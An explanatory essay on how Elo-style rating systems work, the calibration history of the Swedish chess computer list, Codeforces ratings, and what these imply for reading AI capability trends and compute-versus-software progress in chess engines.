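# What competitive rating systems can and cannot tell us about AI capability trends

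## How a rating is calculated and what it assumes

A rating system uses competition results to give each player a number, so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Chess federations, Go servers and programming-contest sites keep such ratings. AI developers use the same scales to report how strong their systems are, usually by quoting a single rating beside those of well-known human players.

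The best-known rating system is named after Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation. That federation has used the system since 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) has used it since 1970 (Elo, 1978, *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*). Most later systems, including the one for programming contests, extend it.

### From results to numbers

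Suppose player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B. The formula in general use today gives A's expected score as

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the expected score is A's average result over a long series of games. Two players with equal ratings each expect ½. As the rating gap grows, the stronger player's expected score rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Elo started with a slightly different curve, based on the bell-shaped normal distribution. The last column shows its values.

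| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds | Expected score on Elo's normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 | 92% |
| 600 | 97% | 32 to 1 | 98% |

An expected score of 76% could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Ratings are closer together where draws are common. In their 1974 Moscow match, Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi drew 19 of 24 games, and Karpov's 12½–11½ victory corresponds to a rating gap of only 14 points.

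After each game or tournament, a second formula moves the ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is the most that one game can change a rating. Elo gives values from 10, for FIDE's long events and settled players, to 32, for the American federation's weekend tournaments. If K is 32 and a player rated 1600 beats a player rated 1800, the winner's expected score was 0.24 and their actual score was 1. They gain 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, and move to 1624. The loser drops by the same amount, to 1776. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 8 points. When the two ratings are right, these gains and losses cancel over a long series, because the favourite wins about three times as often as they lose. When the ratings are wrong, the imbalance gradually moves them towards values that fit the results.

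How fast ratings change depends on K, and the choice of K is a matter of judgment. With a high K, a rating follows a player's current form but also reflects a good deal of luck. A low K makes the rating steadier but slower to reflect real improvement. Either way, a rating needs a lot of games behind it. Elo estimated that the standard deviation of a rating is 89 points after 10 games, 52 after 30 and 28 after 100, and he regarded ratings based on fewer than 30 games as provisional. Within those limits, the predictions are decent. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer was rated 125 points above Boris Spassky, which implied that he would score 13.4 points in the 20 games they played. He scored 12.5.

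The two curves give noticeably different predictions when the rating gap is very large. At 600 points, the normal curve implies odds of about 58 to 1 and the modern curve about 32 to 1. Elo estimated that a hundred games between players that far apart would not be enough to tell which curve was right, and that it would take about a thousand. A player who wins every game has no definite rating, because any sufficiently high number fits a perfect score. So when a program beats every opponent, its results set only a minimum for its rating, and the exact figure depends on the shape of the curve or on an adjustment to the formula.

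### What a gap means

Statisticians know the modern formula as the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In its original form, as given by VSNi, the publisher of the statistics package GenStat, each player i has a positive ability τ_i, and the chance that i beats j is τ_i / (τ_i + τ_j). This works like a raffle in which each player i holds τ_i tickets and a single draw decides the game. If a player's rating is defined as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their number of tickets, the result is the Elo formula, and a player with ten times as many tickets as another is rated 400 points higher.

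This method is not specific to games. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology and marketing research alongside sport as fields that use such comparisons. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects arguments that lead to the same formula and adds a proof that, under plausible constraints and by one measure of simplicity, it is the simplest model available. That is a fair reason to try the model first, but it is not evidence that the players of any particular game behave as the model assumes.

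The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply along a chain of players. If A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has 3 to 1 odds of beating C, then A must have 9 to 1 odds of beating C. The logarithms of the odds therefore add, so all players can be placed on a single scale.

Equal rating gaps imply only equal odds. A player rated 1400 has the same chances against a player rated 1200 as a 2800 has against a 2600. The two stronger players don't necessarily know more than their opponents by the same amount, and the two 200-point gains don't necessarily take the same work. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counted only 11 players who had ever reached 2800, whereas many club players improve from 1200 to 1400.

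The size of a rating gap depends on the game as well as the players. In a version of chess where a coin toss decided half of all games and the better player won the rest, the better player would score 75%, however large the difference in skill. The formula converts that score to a gap of 191 points. Without the coin toss, the same two players might be 1,000 points apart, even though their skill hadn't changed. For the same reason, it makes no sense to treat a 300-point gap in chess and a 300-point gap in programming as equal progress, or to say that a player rated 2800 is twice as good as one rated 1400. When an AI system's rating rises in a straight line on a chart, each version has the same odds against the one before it. The chart doesn't show whether the system's ability is growing steadily in any other sense.

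### What fixes the level

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The formula therefore cannot set the level of the scale. Elo called the numbers attached to any level of chess skill "entirely arbitrary", and kept 2000 as the mark of a strong amateur because American players were used to it.

Elo's reconstruction of nineteenth-century chess shows the two steps separately. He took 342 games played between 1846 and 1862 by nine masters, gave each master a starting rating of 500, and recalculated the ratings repeatedly until they began to settle. The American Paul Morphy came out at about 695 and the German Adolf Anderssen at about 552, a gap of about 140 points that came from the games. Elo then placed the nine masters on the FIDE scale by adding 2,000 to each rating, a figure he could not have derived from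 the games.

A rating pool is a set of players whose results against one another determine their ratings. An anchor is a player or group whose rating is fixed from outside, which sets the level for everyone else in the pool. Anchoring one pool to another requires games between their members, and it has to be repeated because pools that seldom mix drift apart. Regan describes the drift between FIDE's ratings and those of national federations as proven. Pools of computers that play mostly one another have the same problem, but worse, and the maintainers of the Swedish chess computer list eventually had to recalibrate its ratings.

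### Contests with thousands of entrants

Codeforces is a website that runs timed contests in which thousands of people write short programs to solve the same set of problems. Entrants don't play each other, but are ranked at the end of the contest. In *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), the site's creator, Mike Mirzayanov, explains how it calculates ratings from these rankings. The system treats every pair of entrants as if they had played a game and the one who placed higher had won.

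Before the contest, the Elo formula converts each pair of ratings into the chance that one entrant will finish ahead of the other. Adding the chances that each rival finishes ahead of an entrant gives the expected number of rivals ahead of them, even though the results are not independent. The entrant's expected place, which Mirzayanov calls the seed, is one more than that number.

With four entrants one can do it by hand.

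| Entrant | Rating | Chances that each rival finishes ahead | Expected place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 0.24 (B), 0.09 (C), 0.03 (D) | 1.36 |
| B | 1800 | 0.76 (A), 0.24 (C), 0.09 (D) | 2.09 |
| C | 1600 | 0.91 (A), 0.76 (B), 0.24 (D) | 2.91 |
| D | 1400 | 0.97 (A), 0.91 (B), 0.76 (C) | 3.64 |

The expected places add up to 10 because the actual places are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A is the favourite, but its expected place is worse than first because it sometimes finishes lower and can never finish higher.

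This effect grows in a big field. Mirzayanov gives the example of a 2015 round in which the top competitor, tourist, had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another top competitor, Petr, had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 10.7. By the formula, Petr had only a 6% chance of finishing ahead of tourist, so nearly all of the 0.7 above first place came from small chances spread over the rest of the field. Expected place therefore differs from rank on the rating list. For example, someone rated 3000 who faces 999 rivals rated 2999 is first on the list but should expect to finish around 499th.

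After the contest, the site takes the geometric mean of an entrant's expected and actual places. It finds the rating at which the entrant would be expected to finish in that place, then moves the entrant's rating halfway there. Suppose C, rated 1600 and expected to place 2.91, wins the four-person contest. The geometric mean of 2.91 and 1 is 1.71. Against A, B and D, a player would need a rating of about 2025 to expect a place of 1.71, so C's rating rises halfway, to about 1812 before corrections, which is a very large jump for one contest. In *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, the competitor rng_58 (2017) estimated that about a quarter of any new Codeforces rating comes from the latest contest alone, and argued for smaller changes, at least when ratings fall.

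Small details of the calculation have the most effect on the highest ratings. In 2016, after Codeforces users noticed tourist's rating rising sharply, Mirzayanov found that the code for the hypothetical rating counted each entrant among their own rivals, so tourist got credit for beating himself whenever he won. The code had been public for months without anyone spotting the error. It made a visible difference only to the few people with very high ratings, and Mirzayanov recalculated the history. Frontier AI systems now get Codeforces ratings in that same range, where there are few humans to compare them with.

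### What the number takes for granted

All of this rests on assumptions that hold fairly well among human chess players in one federation, and much less obviously elsewhere.

One assumption is that a single number captures each player's skill, and that the chances in a game depend only on the gap between the two players' numbers. This fails most plainly when results are non-transitive, meaning that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose each player wins nine games in ten against the opponent they usually beat. If all three meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. If A and C never meet, A settles 382 points above B, and B settles 382 above C, so A's rating implies a 99% score against C, who would in fact beat A nine times out of ten. *Elo Ratings in the Presence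 of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the system still settles on a set of ratings when skill does not line up on one scale, but that those ratings depend on who plays whom. The ratings alone do not reveal this problem, and Go programs have since provided real cases of it.

The formula can fail even when there is no cycle. A may be the favourite against B and C, and B the favourite against C, but A's odds against C may not equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real games in its subtitle as "transitive, not additive". *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as hybrids, with a transitive and a cyclic part. Both can be true, since the cyclic part may be strong enough to change the odds but too weak to turn any favourite into an underdog. To deal with this, researchers have proposed ratings with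 two or more numbers per player, such as a "disc rating" that scores skill and consistency separately. These fit the results better but are harder to read as a ranking, which is presumably why AI developers still quote one number.

Even when a single number could describe a player's strength, a rating only estimates it. Regan notes that players with a 200-point advantage score slightly under 75% in practice, and attributes this to uncertainty in the ratings. For example, if an opponent rated 200 points lower is equally likely to be 100 or 300 points weaker, the stronger player's expected score is 64% in the first case and 85% in the second. The average is 74.5%, slightly less than the 76% expected when the gap is exactly 200 points.

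Comparisons over time also need a stable pool. Pool drift is a change in what a given rating means because the players in the pool have changed. Rating inflation is a rise in ratings with no matching rise in skill, and deflation is the reverse. Elo expected deflation to be normal in a chess pool because a junior who enters at 1200 and retires decades later at 1800 takes 600 points away, and in a closed system those points come from players who have not become any worse. His figures from US Open tournaments show this transfer. On average, juniors below 1700 gained 31 points per event and adults above 1700 lost 11. Elo compared the administrator's job to running a currency, with bonus points and adjustments to K as ways to put new money into circulation.

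Codeforces worries instead about inflation, which Mirzayanov describes as the rich getting richer. After every round, the site subtracts a correction to hold down the total rating of the leading entrants. In 2020 Mirzayanov also cut the starting value the calculation uses for new accounts from 1500 to 1400, so that newcomers would bring fewer points into the pool. One user objected that the starting value is only an additive constant, and that the change in effect gave every existing account 100 points. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and moving the starting value changes what a rating means for people who join before and after. These corrections are sensible for a site that wants its users to trust the leaderboard, but they were not designed to keep the meaning of a 2400 rating the same from one decade to the next. Plotting AI progress against the Codeforces scale assumes that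 the meaning does stay the same.

The last assumption is that players meet under the same conditions. Elo mentions that chess administrators often rate correspondence games separately from games over the board for this reason. For an AI system, the equivalent conditions are the tools, number of attempts, time and computing power it gets, and the method for choosing which of its answers counts. If these differ between two tests of the same model, the results count, for rating purposes, as those of two different players.

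A model's training data may contain the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. The model may then recall an answer that the human entrants had to work out. This makes conditions unequal in a subtler way, with no good parallel in chess. The rating formula cannot detect contamination because it uses only the final places, which are the same whether a solution was remembered or new.

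## The Swedish chess computer list and the date computers passed humans

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials), a group of hobbyists, made the longest-running attempt to rate machines on a human scale. It kept a rating list of chess programs from 1984 until the end of 2023. *Chess ability of the best computers* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), published on Our World in Data, charts the association's figures. The same figures are the basis for the common claim that computers became better at chess than any human in 2006. That date depends on where the association set the level of its scale, which it changed several times.

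### A pool of computers

Members ran the games at home on their own machines, at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games, according to the SSDF's 1995 question-and-answer guide. The standard test was a match of 20 games. Testers tried to give each new program some old opponents as well as current ones, because programmers could tune their opening books (stored sequences of first moves) to beat the rivals then on sale. They were less able to do this against older programs, which they seldom owned. The guide called matches between programs more than 400 points apart "meaningless" because the result was nearly certain.

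Elo's formulas gave each program a rating based on its score and the average rating of its opponents. The same program on a faster computer counted as a separate player. Early ratings could be quite inaccurate. Mephisto Polgar entered the list in 1989 with a rating of 2057 after 94 games, and by 1995 it had played 1,693 games and its rating had fallen to 1973.

The SSDF calibrated its list by entering computers in serious tournaments and using the results of several hundred games against Swedish players. In 1995 it was confident that a program that played enough Swedish opponents would end up close to its listed rating, and it cited the yearly Aegon tournament in the Netherlands as a rough check. But the list followed the Swedish rating scale, and the SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength.

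The anchor was also getting old. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) quotes the SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, who explained in August 2000 that the level had not changed since the summer of 1991 and rested on 337 games played between 1987 and 1991. The association had not managed to arrange any more games for many years.

### 280 points of corrections

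The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page lists the occasions on which the association moved the whole list.

| Year | Change in level |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then a further −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | about −3 |
| 1988 | about −18 |
| 1989 | about −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |
| Total | −280 to −285 |

Every correction was downward, partly because people got better at exploiting the programs' weaknesses. Karlsson mentions that the association sometimes threw out older games for this reason. The top rating on the list rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020, so the corrections add up to about five years of progress.

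The last correction followed a public argument. In December 1999 the list rated the program Chess Tiger at 2696. In the forum thread *Chess Tiger* (1999), Graham Laight pointed out that only 11 people in the world had a higher FIDE rating, and asked whether this could be right. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, replied that the list was valid for computers but had nothing to do with FIDE ratings. He argued that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some could easily have ratings over 2800. Laight answered that the SSDF had used games between computers and humans to link its ratings to human ones. This was true, but the most recent of those games were eight years old.

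Eight months later Karlsson conceded that the best programs were not doing as well against people as the list implied. He compared the list with recent games between computers and rated humans, found the ratings about 100 points too high, and lowered them all by that amount. He did not know whether the error came from differences between Swedish and international ratings, from human learning, or from a "spreading effect" in games between computers. The new calibration also relied on little data. Sonas puts it at about 100 games from 1997 to 2000, against people with an average rating below 2400. Only two of the events involved really strong players.

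Later charts don't show this episode. The usual table of year-end leaders gives Chess Tiger a rating of 2594 for 1999, about 100 points lower than the list showed at the time, because someone applied the correction to earlier ratings too. The curve therefore looks smoother than it did to people following the list.

### Do computers exaggerate the gaps between them?

Lowering every rating by the same amount corrects the overall level but doesn't change the gaps between programs. A few months before the cut, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the gaps were the real problem. In Tomic's view, the top programs were rated too high and the bottom programs too low, because programs had much the same strengths (short-range tactics, tuned opening books) and weaknesses (strategy, long-range plans). An improvement in speed therefore counted fully against another program but less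 against a person, whose strengths and weaknesses could be quite different.

Tomic illustrated this with distances. Suppose each improvement moves a program one unit along some dimension of skill. With one dimension, two improvements put it 2 units ahead. With two dimensions, the steps may also go in different directions, which puts it only √2, or 1.41, units away, and Tomic's average over the possible cases is 1.80. With three dimensions, the average is 1.71. The numbers are only an analogy, because strengths in chess need not combine like distances, but the mechanism is plausible. Sonas gives the example of a program that searches 17 moves ahead, which covers everything a 15-move program does and more, whereas a human opponent doesn't calculate nearly as far as either.

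Tomic proposed fixing this by replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with a number between 200 and 300 when both players are computers. With 250, a 76% score would mean a rating gap of 125 points instead of 200. The right number would come from the results of both weak and strong programs against people.

If the argument is right, programs should have gained fewer points against humans than on the list, and they did. Sonas calculated that the top programs performed at a level of 2444 against rated humans in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and 2709 in 2001–2003, a total rise of 265 points. From the first period to the last, the year-end leaders on the SSDF list rose by about 400 points, or 1.5 times as much. A poster in the thread *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020) found the same factor of 1.5 for computer ratings between 2600 and 3500. The agreement is partly luck,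 since the ratio depends a good deal on the years chosen. In the last three years of Sonas's data, ratings on the list rose about three times as fast as performance against humans.

A 2010 Usenet post, *How accurate are computer ratings compared to Fide Human ratings?*, offers a counterargument. The poster, raylopez99, calculated the rating implied by each of three fairly long matches between a program and a person, and concluded that the Swedish list was "very accurate".

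| Program | SSDF rating | Opponent's FIDE rating | Program's score | Rating implied by the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 10 | 2536 | 2393 | 9½ out of 14 | 2530 |
| Shredder 7 | 2680 | 2350 | 17 out of 20 | 2652 |
| Shredder 9 | 2701 | 2381 | 18 out of 20 | 2755 |

The figures match well, but they are weak evidence. If Shredder 9 had lost one of the games it won, its implied rating would have been about 80 points lower. The SSDF ratings in the table already include the 100-point cut, and without it all three would have been too high, by 46 to 128 points. So the matches are some evidence that Karlsson was right to make the cut. They are little help in judging whether the rating gaps are stretched, because the three programs are only 165 points apart. Their opponents were also about as strong as the people whose games had set the new level, and the list should be most accurate at that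 strength.

Another difficulty with any such test is that the implied rating depends on the opponents. In 2003 Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in two tournaments in Argentina, one with a field 120 points weaker than the other. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, calculated performance ratings of about 2740 against the stronger field and 2620 against the weaker one. In a reply, *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, Donninger (2003), a statistician who wrote the chess program Brutus, objected that Shredder had not become weaker between the two tournaments. Donninger argued that the Elo curve underestimates underdogs' chances when the rating gap is large, so a program that plays weak opponents gets too low a rating.

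The list probably exaggerated the rating gaps between programs, by an amount that nobody has measured well. This doesn't change the order of the programs, but it affects any claim about how many points computers gained on people in a given period.

### 1997 or 2006

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research project AI Impacts, treats the match as the moment when chess programs became superhuman. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), also by AI Impacts, notes that winning the match did not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. It instead picks 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list, above the highest rating any human had achieved by then, Kasparov's 2851.

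The two dates are based on different machines and different kinds of evidence. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that never appeared on the SSDF list, which covered programs that people could buy, running on ordinary computers. The top program on the list at the end of 1997 was rated 2418. A six-game match also gives only a rough estimate of a rating. Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 points, well within the error of a rating based on so few games.

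Regan gets around the shortage of games by rating players on the quality of their moves, as judged by a later program. On this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 ± 190 in 1997 and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260, so Kasparov was probably well below his best. Deep Blue had lost to him 4–2 a year earlier, yet Regan rates its play in that match slightly higher, at 2915. Its 1997 victory may owe as much to Kasparov's form as to its own improvement. Long matches also suit machines, which don't get tired. Sonas found that computers did better against people as a match went on, but found no such effect in tournaments.

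At the time, Deep Blue's win did not settle whether computers had passed humans either. In October 2003 Sonas, in *Man vs Machine*, counted seven consecutive matches and tournaments since 1998 in which top programs and humans rated 2700 or more had finished level. By then the top program on the SSDF list was about to overtake Kasparov's rating. Sonas trusted the results over the list and concluded that computers might not pass the best humans for many years, if ever. His suspicion of the list was reasonable, but his forecast soon proved wrong. In 2005 the chess machine Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2.

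These matches suggest that 2006 is about right. The list alone could not have established that date, because the date is sensitive to the overall level of the ratings. The table below shows the year-end leaders' ratings as usually given, then without the 2000 correction, and then with a second correction of the same size. A second correction is plausible because Sonas thought in 2003 that the ratings had again drifted too high. Ratings above Kasparov's 2851 are in bold.

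| Year | Leader | As listed | Without the 2000 cut | With a second 100-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2709 | 2809 | 2609 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7.0 | 2759 | **2859** | 2659 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2791 | **2891** | 2691 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8.0 | 2800 | **2900** | 2700 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | **2908** | 2708 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | **2902** | **3002** | 2802 |
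| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | **2935** | **3035** | 2835 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | **3238** | **3338** | **3138** |

Leaving out the 100-point correction moves the date to 2002, and applying it twice moves the date to 2008. At the list's average pace, 100 points is about two years of progress, but in one direction it shifts the date by four years because the top rating hardly rose between 2003 and 2005. When the curve is that flat near the threshold, a modest error in the rating level causes a large error in the date.

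### The jump of 2008

AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in the top rating from 1984 to 2018 and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found none of ten years or more. The largest was a 303-point rise in 2008, equal to about four years of progress.

The SSDF had moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer with 256 megabytes of memory to a 2.4 GHz computer with 2 gigabytes at the same time as Rybka 3 replaced Rybka 2.3.1. On the SSDF's figures alone, either change could explain the jump. Katja Grace separated the two effects in a 2013 report, which AI Impacts quotes, by looking at two other lists of chess programs, CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. Both showed a large jump when Rybka 3 appeared, so the new program was clearly much stronger. The jump on the SSDF list was roughly 120 points bigger, which is also how much the average program on that list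 gained at the time. So about 120 of the 303 points came from the new computer, and most of the other 180 or so came from the better program.

After the leap, the top rating stayed between 3216 and 3241 for the next five years. The average gain from 2007 to 2013 was 51 points a year, close to the long-run average. Anyone who had extrapolated from the 2008 list would have greatly overestimated later ratings.

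### The human scale moves too

Comparing programs with people assumes that a given human rating represents the same level of skill over time. Knapp (2011), in *Humans Are Getting Better At Chess*, reports a study that found FIDE ratings stable over time, with perhaps a slight deflation, although chess players have long suspected inflation. There were many more players with very high ratings than in the 1970s because there were more very good players.

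After that, deflation set in. In 2023 Sonas analysed millions of games for FIDE and found that ratings had become far too spread out, so favourites regularly scored less than the formula predicted. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2023) attributes this mainly to the formula for newcomers' first ratings, which set them too low. Underrated newcomers took points from established players, as improving juniors do, and the deflation spread through the pool. One objection was that he had only rediscovered that young players improve and old ones decline. Sonas therefore looked separately at players aged 20 to 38, whose results in 2015–2021 had matched their ratings on average, and maintained that their ratings were also too spread out. A later report, *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, shows the effect directly in five years of games, where players rated below 1400 did better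 against opponents rated about 1400 than their ratings implied.

Sonas proposed compressing ratings of 1000 to 2000 into the range 1400 to 2000, and FIDE did so in March 2024. Every player below 2000 gained 40% of their distance from 2000, so a 1200 player rose to 1520 and an 1800 player to 1880. Sonas estimated that this added about 70 million points to the pool, which had lost about 110 million.

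The correction did not change the records of Kasparov or of Magnus Carlsen, who reached 2882 in 2014, so the 2006 date stands. But a program evenly matched with a 1200-rated player in 2023 would be evenly matched with a 1520-rated player a year later, without any change to the program. FIDE did not correct higher ratings, though Sonas believed that deflation had already reached players rated just under 2500, and probably stronger ones. A program tested against them would get a lower rating than it would have got against equally good players in 2010.

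### Engine lists in 2026

The SSDF's last list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), covered 164,540 games by 440 computers. Lc0 ranked first at 3586, with a margin of error of about 30 points, and Stockfish 16 was second at 3582, with a margin of about 50. Their direct match had ended 20–20. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) had reported Lc0 as the first program to pass 3600, at 3610 after 297 games, but Lc0's rating fell as the testers played more games.

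Other volunteers still maintain rating lists. In May 2026, the blitz list of CCRL (2026) drew on 1.96 million fast games and ranked Stockfish 17.1 first at 3792. By the Elo formula, a human with Carlsen's record rating would draw about one game in 95 against it and lose the rest. Games against people can therefore no longer set the overall level of the ratings, so list-makers set it in other ways. Chess Engines Diary (2025) fixes an older program, Critter 1.6a, at 3230 and calculates all other ratings relative to it.

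Rating levels also differ between lists from the same group. CCRL keeps separate ratings for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, and CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 in that format. CCRL rated the same program at 3797 on a smaller list for a version in which the two sides get different shuffles. The 284-point difference is about as large as all the SSDF's corrections combined.

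The best programs are now hard to tell apart in ordinary chess. In a tournament that SCCT (2025) ran in November 2025, 93% of games were draws, which kept the top four programs within 12 points of one another.

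## What computing power bought in chess, and what forecasters made of it

Chess programs gained rating points at a fairly steady pace for decades, while the computers they ran on became exponentially faster. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses data on programs from 1957 to 2019. On average, ratings rose by 37.6 points and computing power by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Deep Blue's engineers used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov.

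### Why the line is straight

A chess program tries each legal move, each reply to it, and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. Programmers call one move by one player a ply. If every position offered ten moves, a search of four plies would end in 10,000 positions and a search of six plies in 1,000,000. Real programs skip most moves, but each extra ply still multiplies the work. A program running on computers that get faster by a fixed percentage every year can therefore search deeper at a steady rate. If each extra ply adds about the same number of rating points, the program's rating rises in a straight line over time.

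The rating scale also helps make the line straight, because each equal step on it multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when ratings rise steadily with the logarithm of computing power, the underlying Bradley–Terry strength follows a power law. In the raffle, 242 points per tenfold increase means that ten times the computing power gives an engine four times as many tickets. A third measure, the win rate against people, has stopped rising because even an engine with little computing power now wins nearly every game.

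### What one more ply is worth

The first careful measurements came from Belle, a chess computer that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon developed at Bell Laboratories from 1977. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Thompson had two copies of Belle play 20-game matches against each other, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other, at depths from 3 to 8 plies. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply, with no sign of a decline at greater depths. A second experiment in 1983, with 300 games and depths up to 9 plies, gave 217 points. Later tests of four other programs gave between 195 and 232.

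Almost everyone had expected the gains to shrink as programs searched deeper. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that these experiments were too small to show whether the gains shrank. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a gap of 191 rating points, but by Heinz's formula the 95% range runs from about 40 to 480. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games, then ran matches of that length with Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time.

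| Depths compared | Deeper version's wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gap | Gap without the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 plies | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 257 |
| 9 v 8 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 v 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 v 10 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 v 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 191 |

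The gain per ply fell by almost half. The deeper version hardly lost more often, but many of its wins turned into draws. In the last column, which applies the Elo formula to the decisive games alone, the gain fell by only about a quarter. A poster in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* found the same pattern with another program, Gaviota. So a good part of the diminishing returns comes from how the formula counts draws.

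Tests of newer programs show the decline more clearly. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 9 played against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. The extra time added 109 points when the games allowed 15 seconds for 40 moves, 83 points at one minute and about 45 at 20 minutes, though the slowest match had only 100 games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) covers a wider range with a neural-network program, which rated 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, well below the historical average of 242.

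If every program gains less and less from extra computing power, the long straight line exists only because programmers kept writing better programs to replace those that had begun to flatten out.

### Better programs or better computers?

Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power. This figure is based on a correlation over decades in which programmers were also improving their programs, so it probably includes much of the effect of their work. The same paper mentions a test that suggests software mattered more than the figure implies. A modern program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, whereas Deep Blue used vastly more computing power to beat him three years later.

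In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would answer the title's question. He wanted to know how much software improves when people put far more research into it, which matters for predicting what happens once AI systems do AI research. He chose chess for its long history and consistent measurements. One commenter objected that this was selection bias, since a field with a long, smooth record is by definition one without a sudden breakthrough.

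Christiano divided progress into better programs, bigger computers, and programs better adapted to bigger computers. The third category makes it hard to separate the contributions of software and hardware. Programmers design for the machines they have, so a 2021 program may contain ideas that only help when it can search millions of positions, and a 1995 program may gain little from that much computing power. The value of the newer software therefore depends on the level of play at which one compares the two programs.

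Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its old computer, and the tester finds how little computing power the new program needs to match it. In the second, the new program runs on its new computer, and the tester finds how much computing power the old program needs to match it. As an illustration, he supposed that the new program might need 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power. The software would then have become 100 times better by the first measure and 10,000 times better by the second.

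hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran versions of both. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play on level terms. Good home processors had become about 8 times faster over those years. That makes five doublings from software and three from hardware. Going the other way, Stockfish 13 could match Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of its computing power, although this figure rests on only ten games. Over eight years, then, the choice of level made little visible difference.

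hippke also tried to express the split in rating points. The eightfold increase in speed was worth 189 points to Stockfish 3. That is 50% of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, but only 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit one version against another. Here again, close relatives playing each other exaggerate the difference between them, as critics of the Swedish list suspected.

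The longer comparison used Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern hardware, drawing 18 and losing the rest, which implies a gap of 941 points. Stockfish was rated 3630, which puts Rebel at 2689 on that hardware, 274 points above its 2415 on a 1994 Pentium. hippke therefore attributed 23% of the total progress to hardware and 77% to software.

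This split is shaky because the 2415 comes from the SSDF's 1996 list and the 3630 from a different list. Taking off the 100 points that the SSDF later subtracted would raise hardware's share to 28%. Hardware had also become about 200 times faster, which at the historical average should have added about 550 points, twice what hippke found.

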